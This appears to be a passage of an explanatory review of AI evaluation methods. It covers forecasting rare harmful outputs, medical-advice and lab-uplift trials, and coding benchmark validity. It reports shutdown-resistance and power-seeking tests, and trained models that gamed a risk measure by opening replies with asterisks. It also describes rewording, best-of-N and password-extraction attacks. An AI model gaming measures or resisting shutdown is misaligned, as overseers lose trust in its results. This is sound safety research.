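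The study covers single questions whose answers a program or another model can grade. Zhou and colleagues say the method can extend to agents, though they expect some agent tasks to need better automatic grading. The post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the study's secondary authors, also looks forward to scales for propensities. Agent tasks are also harder to rate in advance, because what an agent has to do next depends partly on what it has already done. A coding task that looked like level 2 at the start can become much more demanding if the agent deletes the wrong file.

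## Estimating rare failures at deployment volume

A test of a thousand queries will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries. Users may send a language model billions of queries, so evaluators need ways to estimate the risk of failures they have not seen.

### The rule of three

When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, as a caution about reported complication rates of zero.

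After 1,000 clean trials, a model could still fail 0.3% of the time, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses, though the true number could be zero. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, evaluators would need 30 million clean trials, three times the number of uses in the deployment.

The rule requires no assumption about how failures arise, but it uses very little of the information in a test. It counts a reply that was almost harmful the same as one that was never likely to be harmful.

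### Measuring how close a query comes to failure

Language model output is usually partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. This probability can be above zero even if every reply in the test was safe.

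They use these probabilities to forecast several kinds of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ).

If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

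In most of their tests on harmful information, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute but misses replies that give the same information in other words. Sampling many replies to each query would catch those too, but it takes far more compute.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one reply per request can miss harmful answers. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When the model was set to always produce its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

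To estimate rare failures from fewer replies, researchers have used importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that harmful replies become common, then correct for the change. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, but not an explanation of why the model fails.

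### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which spreads out very small probabilities. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should have a score that about one query in n exceeds, so they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve:

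ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting ψ(n) back to a probability gives the forecast of the worst-query risk.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is therefore 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. Evaluators could thus see no harmful replies in a test of 1,000 queries and still forecast that the worst of 100,000 would produce one about once in 60 attempts.

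### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries seeking harmful information about each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They divided the queries into sets of 100 to 1,000 for testing and 10,000 to 90,000 for simulating deployment. They then measured the worst-query risk for two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base models behind them.

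They also studied unwanted choices, such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown, by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The baseline method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

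| Forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Unwanted choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Unwanted choices: behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 means the estimate is off by a factor of about 50, which is large, though the baseline was off by a factor of about 250. The tail method's estimates were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and their average error fell by 0.68 when the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

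The forecast errors for unwanted choices were small partly because, in many cases, the test had already included a prompt that made the unwanted choice likely, which left little to forecast. In cases where no probability in the test exceeded 50%, the forecasts differed from the actual probability by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any reply that contained a key piece of the harmful information. Their estimates were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the worst test query.

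It also matters whether a method overestimates or underestimates risk. For harmful information, the tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in small models. The paper's own method, which was less biased, did better in two of three models when errors in both directions counted about equally. A rival method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer the rival method, while one who has to investigate every alarm might not.

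The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their test sets. A real deployment can be a million times larger, and nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale.

### What extreme value theory contributes

Jones and colleagues have a stronger reason for the shape of their curve than METR has for its logistic one. They rely on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem from extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare extremes such as record floods. The theorem concerns the largest of many independent draws from the same distribution. If that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution must belong to one of three families, whatever process produced the draws.

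The theorem doesn't determine which family applies to a given model or how many queries are enough. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family, which leads to their straight line, by analogy with the power law for training loss, because sending more queries and keeping the worst is a little like training for longer. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove it correct.

Even a distribution in the right family can have a tail that is not straight. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the normal distribution as an example. A line through its one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values puts the one-in-100,000 value at 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the correct figure is 4.3. A tail that curves the other way makes the forecast too low, which is the more dangerous error.

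The method's formula is therefore supported by a theorem as well as by its match to the data, but its slope and intercept are still a statistical fit to ten points. The theorem supports extrapolation to more queries only while the model and the source of the queries stay the same.

### When the test misses a kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic and forecast replies that started with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend with model size.

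Jones and colleagues always used at least 100 test queries, so forecasting from 44 is a severe test. But forecasts from larger test sets also had errors. In another experiment with a similar measure, Schwarzer and Niekum always forecast for ten times as many prompts as they had tested. Their forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. The scores may flatten near a ceiling that the test doesn't reach, though Schwarzer and Niekum's checks did not confirm this.

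A forecast can be far too low when a rare kind of query is much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of that kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, a forecast based on its ten highest scores reflects only ordinary queries, even though the test and deployment queries come from the same source.

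The problem gets worse if deployed queries come from a different source than the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game whose prompts are meant to make a model reveal a password. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled. They also proved that two sets of scores can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail. A developer therefore can't rule out such a difference by checking that test queries resemble real ones on average.

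### When users search for failures

Jones and colleagues assume that people who misuse a model do not adapt to its replies, but someone who gets a refusal can reword the request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700 with the most effective wording. A user who keeps whichever wording works best is not drawing queries at random from the source the evaluators sampled.

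They also forecast the worst case on unseen wordings, and the results matched the forecast well. But they split the wordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both the test and the simulated deployment. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times larger than the test set, so this was much easier than the forecasts by Jones and colleagues.

Users can also send the same query repeatedly, in which case the average failure rate is not enough to forecast failures. One model might fail 1% of the time on every query, while another always fails on 1% of queries and never on the rest. Over 100 queries chosen at random, both have a 63% chance of failing at least once. If a user picks one query at random and sends it 100 times, the chance is still 63% for the first model but only 1% for the second.

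To forecast the effect of repeated attempts, researchers need to know how failure rates vary between queries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the range 0 to 1. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that many models follow a power law as attempts increase because they have a particular spread of queries with very low success rates. One version of Llama 3 lacked that spread and did not follow the power law, so a formula that works for one model's failures may not work for another's.

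### When the model changes

The tail of the scores depends on the model as well as the queries, so a developer who updates a model has to measure the tail again. Schwarzer and Niekum use this dependence to train models whose tails are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and penalise the model for the error in forecasting the deployment from the test.

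On the toxic prompts, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. The forecasts improved on 33 of 40 sets of prompts kept out of training. The training has not been tested on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

Their first attempts on these prompts also made the forecasts more accurate but ruined the models. The risk measure used only the first word of a reply, and the trained models learned to begin their replies with asterisks. When Schwarzer and Niekum gave some of these models ordinary prompts, none produced a usable reply.

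## From exam scores to people using the model: medical advice and laboratory work

A chatbot's answer to a question about chest pain can help or harm only when someone acts on it. What that person does depends on what they told the chatbot, how they understood the reply and whether they believed it. Most benchmarks don't measure these factors, because they give the model a complete question and grade its answer. Two randomised trials have measured how well people perform with a model's help, one with members of the public judging medical scenarios and one with beginners working in a biology laboratory.

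### Medical advice for the public

Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (preprint 2025, *Nature Medicine* 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether this would help patients. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions.

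The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups could each consult one language model as often as they liked: OpenAI's GPT-4o (340 people), Meta's Llama 3 (343) or Cohere's Command R+ (314), which searches the web before it answers. The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each participant judged at most two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

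When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the model users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If the model users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, that ratio implies that the control group did so in about 47%.

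A public summary by Bean and colleagues concludes that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but it found no significant difference in people's choice of what to do. The 60-point gap between the models and their users may also come partly from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one condition on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named several had more chances to match. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that test format also affects how often health chatbots appear to misjudge urgency.

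### Where the conversations failed

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the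 other to seek emergency care.

People then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions when tested without users. In conversation, it mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant ones. The differences between models in conversation are within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the model that does best alone is also the best adviser.

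A simple causal model separates these steps:

P(success) = a·r + (1 − a)·w.

Here a is the chance that the model's advice contains a right answer, r is the chance that the person gives a right answer when the advice contains one, and w is the chance that the person gives one when it doesn't. In this trial a was about 0.69 and users succeeded in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so r cannot have been much above one half. If a better model raised a to 0.95 while r stayed at one half and w was zero, its users would name a relevant condition in just under 48% of cases, close to the estimate for the control group. An exam score is evidence only about a, and only for questions written the way an examiner would write them.

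A better model could also change r and w, because people may trust it more. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports 736 paired decisions by 46 doctors whose work includes assessing skin conditions. The model's answers or citations were wrong on some questions, and the invitation to the study did not mention this. Access to the model made the doctors more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong. Medical training does not guarantee that people will benefit from AI help. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

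### Exam questions and simulated patients as stand-ins

Trials with people are slow, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two quicker tests would have predicted their results. The first was MedQA, a popular benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and, for each scenario, compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its users' results. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

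The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they would not have shown which scenarios would go badly. The researchers had matched the exam questions to the scenarios by topic, so a different mix of topics can't explain the poor prediction, and the reweighting formula given earlier would not fix it.

The other test replaced the human participants with a language model, which played the patient, consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. The simulated patients' answers also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

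If simulated patients predicted people's results well, people would do about ten points better on scenarios where the simulated patients did ten points better, a slope of 1. For choosing a course of action, the slopes for the three models were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, all three were slightly below zero. Ten scenarios per model is a small sample, but none of the six 95% intervals reached above 0.62. The simulated patients had the same scenarios and advisers as the human participants, so the difference probably lies in what the two groups asked and how they used the replies. Developers could try to make a simulator behave more like real patients, but they would need results from real patients to check it.

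### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, AI systems began to outscore specialists on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own fields, as Luca Righetti recounts in a personal post published by METR (2026). Some developers added safeguards that year because they could not rule out that such scores meant a beginner could do the practical work with a model's help.

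Righetti is a senior author of the trial that addressed the question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five practical tasks that represented skills that could be misused. The researchers randomly gave 76 of them access to the internet only and 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, chosen for their scores on relevant biology benchmarks, ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

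Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was on the core task that most people passed, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. The researchers also tracked 22 stages, and more people in the model group than in the internet group reached each of them except one.

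After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate is an extrapolation because it treats the five tasks as a sample from a larger population of similar ones.

The trial's results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median forecasts for the main outcome.

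| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Nobody had a formula for converting a benchmark score into a beginner's chance of success, so the forecasters had to judge how much a model's knowledge would help a beginner with practical work.

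### How much the null result shows

Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The forecast of 27% was far too high for the trial's conditions, since it implies about 21 successes among 77 people. But the trial does not rule out the forecasters' expectation that models would roughly double the success rate. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual rates, though the ratio between those forecasts is close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks.

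Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. In the model group, 16% passed one of the two harder core tasks and 18% passed the other, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. If success on the two tasks were independent, about 3% would have passed both, but 5.2% passed all three core tasks. The same calculation gives about 2% for the internet group, where 6.6% passed all three. People who passed one hard task evidently tended to pass the other, so the result could change if a few able participants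 landed in one group by chance.

### What the beginners asked and what the models answered

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the benchmarks were poor predictors. Experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks using technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows manual skills better than text can describe them. Between the second and eighth weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

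Participants who used the models more did not do better on the one task with enough data to check. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. But participants chose how much to use the models, and someone who is stuck is likely to ask more questions, which could hide a benefit.

The models also often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found this when they analysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. In the formula above, *a* was lower for the questions that came up in the laboratory than the benchmark scores had suggested. They also found that models released in 2026 gave more accurate advice, but their analysis does not show how well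 beginners would have followed it.

Some of this error appears when benchmark questions become more realistic. *LABBench2* (2026) asks for open answers and often requires models to find information in files or other sources. Their accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the corresponding parts of its predecessor, LAB-Bench. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built the 149 tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* from changes that scientists had made to published procedures during their own work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces another benchmark because existing ones use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, and so may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Such tests can give a better estimate of *a*, but they don't measure what a beginner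 would ask or what they would do with the answer.

### Trials that found benefits

A trial whose tasks did not require laboratory work found a larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on some sets they did better than experts with only the internet.

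Adding a person therefore does not always cancel a model's advantage. One likely reason is that these problems came as written questions. Unlike Bean and colleagues' participants, people did not have to work out what to tell the model. They also did not have to carry out its advice by hand. The trials also differ in their models, participants and subject matter, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Researchers could test the explanation within a single trial by giving some participants a complete description to paste into the chat and having others write their own.

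Training may help as well. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment that researchers at Bocconi University ran in collaboration with the company, with more than 1,000 students. Access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning each improved the students' work on a real-world assignment, in complementary ways. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and a written assignment is closer to what chatbots are tested on than laboratory work is. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training in using language models, but they think beginners may need more, or interfaces that guide their questions and show them what to do.

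Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks. They say it is unclear whether real users would also do better or the gap between models and users would grow. The forecasters who had seen the results of the laboratory trial predicted that if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, 7% of the participants given a model would succeed, rising to 11% in 2030. Righetti warns that a trial measures a model's ability combined with its participants' ability to use it. A trial could therefore underestimate what people will achieve once they have had months to learn to use the model or others have built tools around it.

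### Trials as a check on benchmarks

Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to validate the benchmarks that developers use in between. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four leading models came out while his trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading virology benchmark and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He considers finding skilled staff a greater obstacle than money.

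Benchmarks were more useful for this purpose when models did badly on them. A model that gets most expert questions wrong is unlikely to guide a beginner through difficult work, so developers could cite low scores as evidence that the risk was small. High scores remove that evidence, but they don't show that beginners will succeed.

To predict from a benchmark score how much a model will help its users, researchers would need trials of several models with different scores, and the relationship between score and benefit would have to hold for different kinds of user. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users. The same caution applies to the productivity trials with programmers. Comparing several models in one trial would be a relatively cheap start, since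 most of the costs are fixed and, according to Righetti, adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there.

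## From coding benchmarks to software work

A company that chooses a coding assistant by its benchmark score assumes that code which passes the benchmark's tests is good enough for a project to accept, that accepting it saves developers time, and that the time saved leads to more useful software. Researchers have measured the first two assumptions directly, but for the third they have mostly counted code and merged changes. The studies show where gains disappear, but multiplying their results would not give a meaningful overall loss because they used different models and developers.

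### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a programmer has since dealt with. Programmers propose changes to such projects as pull requests, and the maintainers decide whether to merge them into the official code.

The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other already passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI had 1,699 of the problems each reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 of them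 as SWE-bench Verified.

A score also depends on how evaluators run the test. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when the institute upgraded its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model could process. Epoch AI also deletes the later history of each repository so that models can't look up the human fix.

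### Faulty tests and remembered answers

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

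In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue did not mention. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one programmer fixed three issues at once in a mathematics library, but the benchmark describes only one of them to the model and tests for all three.

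About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. A model that failed only the flawed problems would score about 84%, so flaws in the tests may have caused much of the gap between the best models and a perfect score.

These flaws make scores too low, but models can also score too high if they have trained on the answers. The projects are public, and AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from the project's release notes.

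OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

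### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes good tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They judged whether they would merge each patch without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

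The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. This adjustment narrowed the average gap between test scores and merge rates from 35 percentage points to 24 (standard error 2.7). Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

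Some rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not properly fix the issue, so the tests had missed a real error.

The study does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the maintainers' objections. The maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have made the models look worse. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

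### Whose time a task is measured in

Even an acceptable patch saves little time if the developer could have written it in a few minutes. METR's time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and Kwa and colleagues found in a small experiment that this depends greatly on who does the work. They took five recent issues from one of METR's own repositories, which the models could not have seen in training, and split one in two. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's regular maintainers. The table shows the four issues that both groups attempted, with the average score of OpenAI's o1, where 1 means a maintainer could merge the work unchanged.

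| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | o1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.88 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0.85 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |
| Correct a resampling calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 |

On METR's task suite, o1 had a 50% time horizon of about 39 minutes. The four issues with contractor times are all shorter than that by the maintainers' times, which implies that o1 should usually have succeeded, but longer by the contractors' times, which implies that it should usually have failed. It did well on two of them and scored zero on the other two, as well as on the two issues without contractor times. Kwa and colleagues concluded that contractor times matched the models' results better, but six issues is a very small sample, and neither set of times predicted which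 ones o1 would solve.

The contractors often did not know the project's tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the wider context of the code. Writing the comments was the easiest job for a maintainer, yet none of the three models managed it in about 30 attempts.

The person's speed also determines whether a model is worth using. Suppose that a developer needs m minutes to fix an issue alone, spends c minutes checking a model's attempt, and does the work alone if the attempt fails. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average time is

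c + (1 − p)m,

which is less than m only when p is greater than c/m. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to check an attempt, so on a five-minute issue the model would have to succeed more than 70% of the time. The contractors took eight minutes, and on an 81-minute issue a success rate of 10% would be enough. The threshold for maintainers is probably somewhat lower than 70%, because easy issues were quicker to check than the average, but time spent writing prompts would raise it again. A model that helps a newcomer can therefore cost an expert time.

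### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports an experiment that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each from those projects. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

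The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI not allowed] − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saves time. The developers forecast −24%. Economists forecast −39% and machine-learning experts −38%. The measured effect was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers took longer when they could use AI. After the trial they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster. They were much better at judging the tasks themselves, since their forecasts of how long each would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

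The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them used up the expected time saving. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

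The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew well, as expected from the c/m threshold. Becker and colleagues also found evidence that the AI was less useful in large, old projects with unwritten conventions, but they warn that the trial was too small to test such factors separately. They thought the same tools might well speed up people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since moved to much stronger models and to agents that work on their own for long periods.

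### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

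METR thinks the real saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

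Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time by 10% on eight of them and by 60% on the other two. The average saving is 20%, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure 10%. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis of the data, found savings from 5% to 25% depending on the context, and about 20% overall under assumptions chosen to favour large savings.

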